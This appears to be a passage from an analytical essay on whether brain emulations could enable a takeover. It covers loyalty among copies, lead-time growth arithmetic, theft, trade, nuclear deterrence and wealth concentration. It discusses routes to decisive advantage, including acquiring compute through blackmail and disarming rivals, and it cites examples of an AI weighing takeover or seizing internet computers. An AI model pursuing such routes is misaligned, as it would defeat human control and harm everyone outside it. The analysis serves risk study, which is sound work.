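Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He first argued that smaller groups share values more closely: the parts of one brain more than a family, and a team more than a nation. Both in nature and in human organizations, small groups have enforced loyalty, while large ones have mostly failed to. The pattern is real, but a growing nation or firm has to win over each new member separately, whereas the millionth copy of a loyal soldier starts out as loyal as the first. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), a study of cooperation in China and Europe over the last thousand years, argues that moral commitment within a group makes its rules easier to enforce. This supports Shulman's proposed mechanism but does not show how large such a group can get.

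Hanson also doubted that shared values bring as much coordination as Shulman assumes. People who want exactly the same thing can still get in each other's way. A bureaucracy of copies would still need accounts, schedules and a chain of command, but the hard part of a coup is usually finding enough people who will go through with it.

Hanson's next objection was that Shulman seemed to picture values as a small file that could easily be inserted into many different minds. In a real mind, values may be closely connected to everything else, so that parts that adapt to different circumstances also develop different values, and detecting the differences could take a lot of work. This would be a serious problem for a designer trying to give one set of goals to a varied workforce. Shulman's method avoids it by copying the whole mind and discarding the copy before it changes much.

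Hanson pointed out a drawback of that method. Copies that work at different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The loss would be severe for scientists, generals and diplomats, but small for guards and censors. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that employers will usually copy whole teams together. A ruler could avoid some of the loss by testing and copying a varied staff in the same way, but he would then have to trust every member of it instead of one person.

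Hanson also argued that genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility, though he gave no measurements. But people already differ a great deal in loyalty, and an owner can look for an unusually loyal candidate without altering anyone.

His best objection is that most of the gains do not require devotion. Farmers have long starved when their land did not yield enough, and property rights, contracts and trade organized their work without any shared devotion. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computing. It would have to accept those terms peacefully, but it would not have to care about a superorganism, which is a much stronger requirement. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to stop other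 lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and it would take little more to apply the same rules among copies of one person.

This greatly weakens the claim that competition must produce superorganisms. If contracts can achieve nearly all of the productivity gain, the devoted lineage in the example above might earn $1.01 instead of $1.20, and the costs of enforcing uniformity could easily cancel that advantage. But a group that wants to overthrow the courts cannot rely on those courts to enforce its contracts with its soldiers. It therefore has reason to want loyal soldiers, even if loyalty makes them less productive.

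Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours, but still far smaller than the whole civilization. In a later addition, he granted that workers doing a range of similar tasks would naturally be copies of one intensely trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better as a result. Neither had any data on emulations. Hanson's arguments are stronger on what a peaceful market would produce, but Premise 2 depends only on what a determined government could build, and Shulman's arguments are stronger there.

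### A thousand copies of one ambitious person

Suppose an ambitious politician survives his brain scan and starts a thousand copies of himself. Each copy remembers his childhood, his plan, his passwords and his expectation that he would rule. If he mainly wanted his program to win, no matter who ended up in charge, he now has a thousand allies. But if he wanted to be in charge himself, he and all the copies now want the same position.

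*Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls wishes of the second sort indexical, because they refer to the particular person who has them, and says that loyalty between copy and original has a lot to do with how indexical someone's values are. It is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. It also holds that for some people, but not all, near-perfect loyalty is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely for the original's sake. Its author would not expect to scheme against the original if he or she were the copy, but allows that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take "its own" life back.

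Copies who care a little about the original could still remove him from power and let him live in comfort. He can reduce this risk by settling before the scan what each copy will get. At that point he can imagine waking as any of them, so he has a reason to promise them all a good share. After the scan, a copy who knows he got less than another will keep the bargain if breaking it is dangerous or if he still feels bound by it. He also knows how the original thinks, which makes him hard to deceive.

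The problem gets worse over time. One commenter on the post said that his values had changed over ten years and that a much faster copy would soon diverge. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience ten years in less than four days. The author replied that people usually endorse such changes and feel some affection for their past selves, but also wrote in the post that without countermeasures a copy would tend to drift away from its original. Restoring the copies every evening would prevent most of this drift, but the politician's ministers would then not remember last week's negotiations unless they read notes written by somebody else.

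Copies may also all fail together. If each of 1,000 human guards independently has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, about ten are disloyal, and the others can arrest them. If the 1,000 guards are instead copies of one person, who has a 1 percent chance of turning disloyal in a given situation, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them turns and a 1 percent chance that they all do. That may be a good gamble, but human plots usually need several people who do not yet know whether they can trust one another, and identical guards who turned would not have that doubt.

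*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of clones, includes both deeply loyal lineages and, as a failure mode, a fictional woman named Doris Finch who defects. Fiction can't settle the question, but reasoning also suggests that both outcomes are possible. An ambitious man's copies would probably obey him in short jobs and compete with him in long ones. He would do better to fill the army with copies of someone who never wanted to rule, such as a devoted bodyguard, and to make few copies of himself.

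### Choosing the person to copy

The choice of whom to scan may matter more than any later control. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson forecasts that people will scan a few hundred to a thousand brains, mostly from the most productive people on the planet. He expects the first volunteers to be highly paid people who live in a world that forbids slavery and do not expect to become slaves. He also found that psychologists group docility with traits that correlate with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive. A selfish owner might accept lower productivity, and he needs only one suitable person to scan.

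Even people with good intentions might choose the wrong people to emulate. A commenter on the 2025 post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that a machine perfectly loyal to such a man's values would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. The commenter also worried about otherwise decent people whose highest ideal is controlling how everyone else behaves. The author replied that they planned to emulate more than ten people, at least once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be evil, the author expected the rest to band together and enforce norms, "exactly like we do now".

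This works if the emulations have similar amounts of computing, but fails if one of the ten can make a million copies of himself before the other nine react. Another commenter asked why the first emulations, once in power, would let anyone else in. The author could not guarantee that they would, but said he or she would bring in many like-minded people next rather than become a singleton. The author proposed selecting the first few batches for philosophical competence. The commenter replied that such people are disproportionately atheists, so many would oppose them as unrepresentative, and that even carefully selected candidates were rather frightening, because power corrupts.

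*3. Uploading*, an earlier post in a series on AI and ethics, puts this more strongly. It notes that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, though they may be a biased sample, and suggests that even a very moral person with somewhat superhuman abilities risks becoming a micromanaging autocrat. It adds that luxury would not satisfy a dictator, who also wants security and admiration and has usually made too many enemies to retire safely. Much of the post concerns minds that raise their own intelligence enormously, which is outside the present scenario, but a dictator can fear his enemies without being any more intelligent.

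The bias in the sample affects how much careful selection could help. If autocrats are bad because ruthless people seek the job, selection could solve most of the problem, but if the job makes them bad, selection can only delay it. Emulation offers a new test, because testers can lead a candidate in a simulated world to believe that he already rules the real one. They could watch a hundred copies of him through a simulated decade in office and reject him if even one became cruel. But a candidate who knew about such tests might behave well for as long as he suspected he was in one.

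Restoring the ruler from a file saved before he took office would remove the effects of flattery and fear, but it would also erase his knowledge of what he had done and promised. Someone else would have to remember those things and decide when to restore him, and that person would hold the power.

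## How a lead could become lasting control

Premise 4 is that the first holder of emulations turns an advantage into lasting control before rivals catch up. A person with a million loyal copies does not yet rule anyone else. Other states have armies, other firms have laboratories, and some of these rivals may be only months away from emulations of their own. This premise is the hardest to defend, because most people who got a powerful technology first did not gain lasting control.

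### What a decisive lead would have to do

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that the chance of one project gaining such a lead depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff takes hours or days, one project will probably finish before another starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could have either outcome.

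*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Only the first superpower requires an intelligence explosion, and an owner of emulations might meet that standard for most of the six through numbers alone. Fifty million tireless emulated hackers, all competent but none a genius, would probably outclass all other hackers.

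Bostrom also argues in the chapter that a singleton needs surprisingly little ability once it has no opponents. If it is patient and careful about catastrophes, human intelligence is enough for it to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. On this view, the hard part is getting rid of the opponents.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the summary, objects that Bostrom links intelligence too closely to power. He suggests that a supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. This objection barely weakens the emulation scenario, which relies on having more workers, because a state with ten times as many engineers, soldiers and spies is plainly stronger.

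### Lead time and doubling time

Suppose two rivals each start with N emulations, and each doubles its stock every D years. The follower starts L years after the leader. At any time t after both have started, the leader has N × 2^(t/D) emulations and the follower has N × 2^((t−L)/D). When we divide one by the other, N and t cancel, and the leader has 2^(L/D) times as many. The leader's share of their combined total is therefore

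1 / (1 + 2^(−L/D))

| Doubling time | Lead of 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years (3% growth a year) | 50.1% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| 1 year | 51.4% | 58.6% | 66.7% | 94.1% |
| 3 months | 55.8% | 80.0% | 94.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 66.7% | 98.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In an economy that grows at 3 percent a year, a firm that starts a year before an otherwise equal rival ends up with about 51 percent of their combined stock. If stocks double every year, the same head start gives it 67 percent, and if they double every month, over 99.9 percent. This calculation assumes no increase in intelligence. The leader's share depends on how many times stocks double during its lead. About three doublings give it 90 percent, and ten give it 99.9 percent.

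Stories of sudden takeover rely on the same arithmetic. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a state only one day ahead in running emulated researchers, in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. Hanson took this to require a doubling time much shorter than a day. With a doubling time of two hours, a one-day lead contains twelve doublings, as many as a one-year lead with monthly doubling. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much computing hardware the leader already had, and he also allowed for a slower run-up in which no spare hardware was available.

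Rivals might join forces, which is a good defense if the leader is only one or two doublings ahead. If n followers all start L years late and stocks double every D years, the leader's share becomes 1/(1 + n × 2^(−L/D)). Twenty followers a year behind would hold the leader to 9 percent if stocks doubled every year. If stocks doubled every month, the leader would be twelve doublings ahead and would still have 99.5 percent, so the coalition would be nearly useless.

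The formula assumes that growth continues without limit. Suppose instead that stocks double monthly but the leader runs out of electricity and chips after ten months, with a thousand times its original workforce. A follower that starts at month 12 and can find its own electricity and chips will draw level at month 22. To stay ahead, the leader has about a year after its growth stops to disarm its rivals or occupy the resources they would need.

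### How long the lead might be

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race in which the leader stays fairly close to its competitors. Exclusive rights to an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate ten years of losses, and the remaining groups learn from those failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative, and investors respond by putting enormous sums into its competitors. Hanson doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because he cannot imagine many different ways to emulate a brain.

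The leader then has to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects the cost to fall easily by several orders of magnitude, with the remaining savings coming from thousands of small improvements, which another group may be better at finding. Winning over regulators and customers could take months or years. The eventual winner might make Bill Gates look like "a tribal chief proud of having more feathers in his cap", and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson does not expect greater dominance than that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

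At the monthly doubling that Hanson later predicted, a one-year lead would give the leader about 4,000 times as many emulations as its nearest rival. By contrast, Britain's economy took decades to double during the Industrial Revolution, so even a fifty-year lead contained only one or two doublings. Hanson's conclusion therefore has to rest on rivals sharing in the growth, because the leader sells them emulations or its methods leak, rather than on the lead being short.

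In a guest post for the debate, the economist James Miller gave a reason to expect plenty of warning. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak computers for a thousand hours. Its emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. It would be useless as a worker, but it would show everyone years in advance that cheap emulations were coming. This did not reassure Miller, who expected governments to spend trillions on crash programs. He thought the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to develop them first, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

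Whether anyone gets such a warning depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios and recorded whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience was the last to be ready for the first emulation. Computing power was last in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When computing power comes last, researchers emulate smaller animals first, so it is easy to see that human emulation is approaching. The breakthrough can arrive suddenly if neuroscience comes last, after many years without apparent progress.

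Computers may have become very cheap by the time the first emulation works. Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run on that day. If computing power was the bottleneck, the money could run one at most. If it was not, most of the central results are below a thousand, but the range stretches into the billions and beyond. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases and says that his inputs are largely his own guesses. With older data on computer prices, neuroscience becomes the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent.

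A thousandfold surplus equals ten doublings on the first day. A rival who makes the same breakthrough a year later gets the same surplus, so the final shares in the table don't change. But during that year the leader has a large workforce instead of one expensive demonstration. Hanson conceded much of this in a later post, "Total Tech Wars". If one group made the last key modeling breakthrough when emulations already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth. If it also thought it was in an all-out war, it might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power.

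### When growth speeds up with size

So far both rivals have doubled at the same pace. In his guest post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman argued that the leader would grow faster because it was bigger. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can put its emulations to work on making emulations cheaper, and only hardware limits how many it can use. Shulman wrote s for the years of research done so far, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

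ds/dt = h × e

where e depends on s. Shulman left that dependence open, and most of the disagreement is hidden in it.

If e rises in proportion to s, research doubles at a steady pace, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. Suppose the leader's research doubles every six months, while a rival with half the hardware takes a year. A one-year head start puts the leader 4 to 1 ahead when the rival begins, and four years later it is 64 to 1 ahead. The gap keeps widening because the leader's research doubles twice as often.

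Diminishing returns shrink the leader's relative advantage. If efficiency, e, rises only with the square root of s, it grows linearly over time. With equal hardware and a one-year head start, the leader is twice as efficient as its rival two years after starting, but only 11 percent more efficient after ten. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the leader's percentage advantage eventually becomes too small to matter.

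Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations even a hundred or a thousand times cheaper to run without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. People who understood it that well could also make the minds cleverer, which would lead to an ordinary intelligence explosion. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy far more detail than necessary, so engineers could greatly reduce the cost by leaving some of it out. That is plausible, but these savings end once the unnecessary detail is gone. In a world without an intelligence explosion, cheaper emulations probably give the leader a burst of growth that later tapers off.

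Hanson instead objected that Shulman was confusing wealth with an advantage in getting more wealth. He argued that anyone with money can invest in research, and that a firm using its own emulated engineer gives up what someone else would have paid for the engineer's time, so its researchers are not really cheap. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that a firm with the only good design can turn money into progress far more efficiently than anyone else, and that it would lose this advantage by selling the technology. Lenders would also have reason to worry, since no court could make the winner of such a race repay them.

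Hanson is right if emulated engineers are for sale, because the follower can then hire the same ones the leader uses. If the leader refuses to sell, the follower has to use human engineers, and the leader's research costs less than the follower's. The leader therefore gets increasing returns only if it keeps its emulations to itself.

### Theft, leaks and suppliers

If a rival steals a working emulation after one month, a one-year lead shrinks to one month. With monthly doubling, that reduces the leader's share from over 99.9 percent to 67 percent. The thief may also have more hardware. Starting with k times the leader's original hardware in effect shortens the lead by log₂k doublings. A large country with sixteen times as many computers as the small firm it steals from therefore cancels out four doublings, which is four months of lead at the fastest pace in the table and four years if stocks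 double annually.

Hanson argued that leaks kept the first farmers and manufacturers from pulling far ahead. Shulman replied that organizations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathized with communism, but it did much better at keeping them from the Nazis. An organization staffed by copies of one tested loyalist would have fewer members who sympathized with a rival. If emulations double every month, a few months of secrecy are enough to get well ahead, so Shulman's examples are more relevant than Hanson's example of farming, which spread over centuries.

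Trade also restrains a leader. In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argues that people who write about the future expect small groups to be far more self-sufficient than they will be. Modern production depends on suppliers worldwide, and an isolated group, however capable, falls behind one that trades. Yudkowsky answered that computers already do most of their work on their own processors instead of sending it to distant specialists, and that automation is most useful when nobody has to wait for a human.

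The supply of chips is an obvious limit on how fast an owner can add emulations. He may be able to double their number by renting computers until he has rented all there are. After that, he can add emulations only as fast as factories make more computers, and other people own those factories. They can raise their prices, sell to his rivals as well or cut him off. To escape this limit, he would have to control chip factories, power stations and the mines that supply them.

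Shulman thought a government could avoid the first part of this problem by giving a project much of the country's server capacity, enough to run many millions of copies at once. A private group would need other methods, such as selling music, games, books or telephone sex over the internet without revealing who was doing the work, or approaching a few dozen billionaires with promises, threats or blackmail. But its emulations would still be running on computers that other people could switch off.

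### Trade or conquest

Even a leader with twelve doublings might use them to get rich rather than to take control. Hanson argued that emulation is like any other technology that lowers costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He expected firms and countries to adopt it for profit, and the owners of old industries to mostly invest in the new ones. He told Shulman that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and argued that talk of a winner-take-all race could start a total war, because such a war exists exactly when some substantial group believes it does.

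Shulman had argued that no American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it to a private firm. Emulation would drive wages below what humans need to live on, upset the military balance and force democracies either to deny most of their population the vote or hand over power to the emulations. A government that took over the project would then face rivals who could do the same a few months later. It would have a strong reason to disarm them first, even if it only wanted to prevent the chaos that Hanson's free market might bring. Shulman also thought that the usual reasons for restraint would weaken. Rulers often spare outsiders because they can trade with them or tax them, and both reasons disappear when the outsiders' labor is worth less than the food they eat. He did not think war was inevitable and said he would prefer treaties backed by inspections.

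Yudkowsky illustrated the temptation with made-up payoffs for an AI with harmful goals: 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If failure is worth nothing, the AI does better on average by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. A human ruler's payoffs are probably much closer together. Someone who already has everything money can buy would be foolish to risk it for a 1 percent chance of ruling the world. Fear may be the stronger motive, because a leader who expects a rival to seize control next year has much less to lose by acting now.

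In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who is expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, offer to work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and will soon be deleted. If they fight back, other emulations that expect the same fate may join them, and the human owners could lose everything. If they go quietly, Shulman argues, somebody has a way to make millions of people accept their own deletion, and could use it to build an obedient army.

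Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that many poor societies have accepted starvation, slavery and the killing of the old, and that most were not totalitarian. He suggested that owners could avoid revolts in ordinary ways, such as fitting hardware with devices that disable it when payments stop, spreading copies out so that they do not all become obsolete together in one place, or promising retirement on a slow, cheap computer. The owner who switches off a copy of Alice might be another copy of Alice. Shulman asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use such methods to take over the world. Hanson gave no number, but said that being able to repossess hardware and check a worker's record was nowhere near enough for world tyranny, and asked for a detailed model. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain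 it.

The debate ended there, and neither side had shown much. Hanson's methods would keep the peace among workers with thousands of different owners without bringing any single owner to power. But nearly all of these methods would work just as well for one owner with an army. Shulman's six-month lead would give the leader 98.5 percent of the total if stocks doubled monthly and 59 percent if they doubled yearly, so the two men may have disagreed more about the speed of growth than about human nature.

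### Armies that already exist

To dominate the world, a leading project has to outgrow everyone else combined, not just its closest rival. Suppose its first emulations are worth one ten-thousandth of everyone else's workers and weapons combined. If their worth doubles every month, it reaches 41 percent of the rest of the world's after a year and overtakes it in the fourteenth month. If it doubles every year, overtaking the rest takes more than thirteen years, which gives other countries and companies plenty of time to build their own emulations. Power can only roughly be added up this way, but the calculation shows why a project far ahead of its closest rival may still be far from able to dominate the world.

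The addition is misleading because a country with a few hundred nuclear warheads and no emulations could still destroy the leader's data centers. The risk would be greatest if emulations lived close together so that they could talk without delay. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson has suggested, a few big bombs could wipe them all out. The leader could keep backup copies elsewhere, but it would still need computers to run them on. Shulman granted that a foreign attack on his imagined leading state would mean nuclear war, as it would today.

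To overcome nuclear deterrence, the leader would have to find and disable the warheads, build a defense that stops nearly all of them, or persuade the people who control them to give up. All three involve physical work, and thinking a thousand times faster does not make digging tunnels or launching satellites a thousand times faster. Hacking and bribery might be quicker. If the existing powers can see that they will be helpless in a year, they have a reason to strike or threaten early, which gives the leader another reason to keep its lead secret.

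The one clear historical test counts against premise 4. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated a first strike, as Miller reminded Hanson, but the government did not follow his advice. The test is imperfect, partly because America had few bombs for most of that period. Its leaders would also have had to persuade voters, generals and allies, while a selfish actor with an army of copies would need fewer people's support.

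### Secure computers and open research

Much of this depends on whether computers can keep intruders out. Eckersley and Sandberg link the safety of emulation to the security of processors. They conclude that publishing research methods openly would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

The lead-time formula suggests why. If computers are secure, a leader that keeps its research secret keeps its whole lead, because nobody can steal the emulation. If the research is open, everyone starts at about the same time, and L is close to zero. If computers are insecure, thieves can also learn from published research how to run an emulation, then run it on hardware they seize. A thief could double his number of emulations as fast as he could break into computers, without waiting for anyone to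 build them. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against its competitors, so being first could matter a great deal here too.

One of Eckersley and Sandberg's conflict scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a notice on a science-fiction forum, singled it out as intriguing and disturbing. If attackers always win, a selfish owner is in danger too, since his rivals can steal or sabotage his workforce. He and his rivals would each have reason to attack first.

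Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software, based on some arguments that computers can be made secure. They also say that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while processors are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. This fits the worry about a large surplus of cheap computers. But an early arrival is not necessarily a sign of safety, because in Sandberg's model the scenarios in which neuroscience comes last tend to be among the earlier ones, and they can bring a sudden breakthrough and a large surplus.

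Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Based on his model, Sandberg similarly warns that a few brains may become the templates for many emulations when scanning is the last step. A larger first population would make it harder for one person's copies to fill every post.

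Publishing the software would still leave some groups with more computers than others. If all the rivals started on the same day with the same code and grew at the same rate, each one's share of the emulations would stay equal to its initial share of the hardware.

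## Domination through wealth

If the person with the most hardware has the most emulations, a rich person can gain that lead by buying computers, without theft or military force. In this version of the scenario, a few people buy most of the hardware and most of the emulated labor that runs on it, and everyone else loses their income and then their influence.

### Where the wages go

Copying pushes wages down to about the cost of running an emulation. If that cost is $20,000 a year, a firm that used to pay a human accountant $80,000 now pays a total of $20,000 to a computer maker, a power company and a landlord. The other $60,000 goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers if competition forces it to cut prices.

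According to *Superintelligence 17*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, capital earns all of the income when substitutes for human labor are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law protects property strongly.

Investors could collect this income with or without slavery. If the law treats emulations as property, their owners keep whatever they earn above their running costs. If emulations are free, investors can lend them the price of their hardware and take the repayments out of their wages, as Hanson described in 1994. In both cases, competition cuts the profit on anything factories can make more of, so over the long run the gains go to the owners of resources that can't be manufactured, such as land and minerals.

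### From 5 percent to half

In an invented example, a group owns 5 percent of all wealth, and its holdings grow 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The group starts with 1/19 as much wealth as everyone else combined. If growth compounds continuously, its share of the total after t years is

1 / (1 + 19 × e^(−0.1t))

The share reaches half when e^(0.1t) equals 19, which takes about 29 years. It reaches 90 percent after 51 years. The time to reach half depends much more on the gap in growth rates than on the starting share:

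| Starting share | Gap of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 294 years | 147 | 59 | 29 |
| 1% | 460 years | 230 | 92 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 691 years | 345 | 138 | 69 |

The group can come to own half of all wealth without taking anything from anyone. If everyone else's wealth grows by 5 percent a year, it more than quadruples in those 29 years, even as their share of the total falls from 95 percent to 50 percent. They end up richer but with much less influence over what the economy produces.

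A ten-point gap in annual growth rates would be extraordinary today, but rapid growth could produce one even if no one changed the share of returns they reinvest. Suppose the group reinvests 90 percent of its returns and everyone else reinvests 70 percent. At a return of 5 percent a year, the group's wealth grows 4.5 percent and everyone else's 3.5 percent, so the group needs about 306 years to go from 5 percent of all wealth to half. At a return of 100 percent, the growth rates are 90 and 70 percent, and the group needs about 26 years.

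Taxes could stop this. A yearly tax of 10 percent on the group's wealth would close a ten-point gap, but governments find it hard to tax the very rich. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) reports the economist Gabriel Zucman's figures for France, where working-class people pay an effective tax rate of about 45 percent, the middle classes about 50 percent and the ultra-rich 13 percent.

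Spending would also slow the growth of the group's wealth, but a person worth $100 billion would have to spend $10 billion a year to cancel a ten-percentage-point gap. Few people could spend that much on themselves, though a private army might cost as much.

Dividing a fortune among heirs can offset a small gap between its growth rate and that of other people's wealth, but not a large one. If the fortune grows two percentage points a year faster, it multiplies by 1.8 relative to other people's wealth over 30 years, so three heirs each end up relatively poorer than their parent. If it grows ten points faster, it multiplies by 20, and each heir ends up almost seven times as rich, relative to everyone else, as the parent was. An emulated owner might never die, but if he copied himself, he would have to decide whether the copies shared one fortune or split it.

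Competition closes the gap if other people can buy the same assets, but it can also replace one rich group with another. Beren (2024) points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that early industrialists started with much less capital than landowners but rapidly eclipsed them, because factories paid better than land and were easier to expand. Today's billionaires might likewise lose out to whoever owns the first good scanning company, though that would not help people who own nothing.

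### Hanson on shares, taxes and bans

Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everyone could gain from emulation if they owned the right assets. In his example, most people hold about the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. If enough of the emulations' wages go to repaying loans, these people's investment income rises by more than their wages fall, so they could stop working and still get richer. Hanson suggested that people might prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

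How well this works depends on the size of the savings and the speed of growth, and it doesn't work at all for a household with no shares. If a household earns $60,000 in wages and $5,000 in dividends and then loses its wages, its dividends must grow thirteenfold to restore its income. That takes less than four years if dividends double annually, and almost 90 years if they grow by 3 percent a year.

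Bostrom was more pessimistic and thought most humans might become "idle rentiers", living poorly on savings or state subsidies and unable to afford the new medicine. *Superintelligence 18*, a later post from the same reading group, called this unlikely. It argued that humans with some capital would do quite well unless someone stole much of it or maneuvered them out of it, or the human population grew enormously.

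To help people who lose out anyway, Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, because if one country banned emulation, another would eventually develop it. With a tax on emulations and their copies, total wealth would grow more slowly than if they were untaxed, but still faster than if there were no emulations, and the government could give the money to the losers. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich. It would also raise little from emulations whose wages barely cover their running costs, so to raise much revenue a government would have to tax the owners of the hardware, the loans and the land.

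The bioethicist James Hughes called the 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". In an email exchange published as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, he said that owning a few mutual funds did not reassure him, because unaccountable elites already controlled his political institutions. He wanted a basic income, redistribution from rich to poor, and limits on copying.

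Hanson replied that he did not oppose redistribution but needed to know who counted as poor. A family of a million copies may be rich as a whole while each copy earns almost nothing. A human without a job may have far more income than any of these copies but still not enough to live on. Hanson also said that his scenario was compatible with high or low concentration of ownership, and that he was not predicting a few very rich emulations. The 1994 essay therefore does not by itself support the idea that a small group ends up with everything.

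Hanson's objection to minimum wages is more persuasive. Suppose hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million if he obeyed the law. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not complain. A government would have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or work out how many workers each product requires, and other countries would have to do the same. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. A tax on land is much easier to enforce because owners cannot hide land.

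### Trammell and Patel on full automation

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on what happens to wealth once machines can do all work. They write about AI and robots, but emulations with robot bodies would fit their assumptions. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it.

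Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that extra capital was of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and each worker earned more, so capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labor by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. In the standard model with constant σ, capital income divided by wages is proportional to

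(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital and L is labor. Suppose capital gets 35 percent of income today and the amount of capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls below 1 percent. It stays at 35 percent if σ is 1, rises to 84 percent if σ is 2, and reaches 98 percent if machines replace workers perfectly. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates to show that capital has not been highly substitutable for labor, at least in the United States. They expect full automation to change that.

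They use "full automation" to mean that machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Some people may still work, perhaps for high wages, but nobody needs them to. If everyone then had the same tax rate, saving rate and returns, and no shocks to their wealth, inequality would settle at a very high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person receives all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

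If the rich also save more or earn more on their investments, inequality keeps growing. Trammell and Patel think both are likely. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1 percent. The bottom half have about half of their wealth in real estate, and ordinary houses don't help build robots. The fastest-growing firms are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

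Their remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. It would have to be worldwide, because investors would move their money elsewhere if only one country imposed it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If he puts all his new investment in the other country, he will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade at a 5 percent return, and within a year at 100 percent. Today large countries can easily punish tax havens, as the United States did when it threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax and ended Swiss banking secrecy. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

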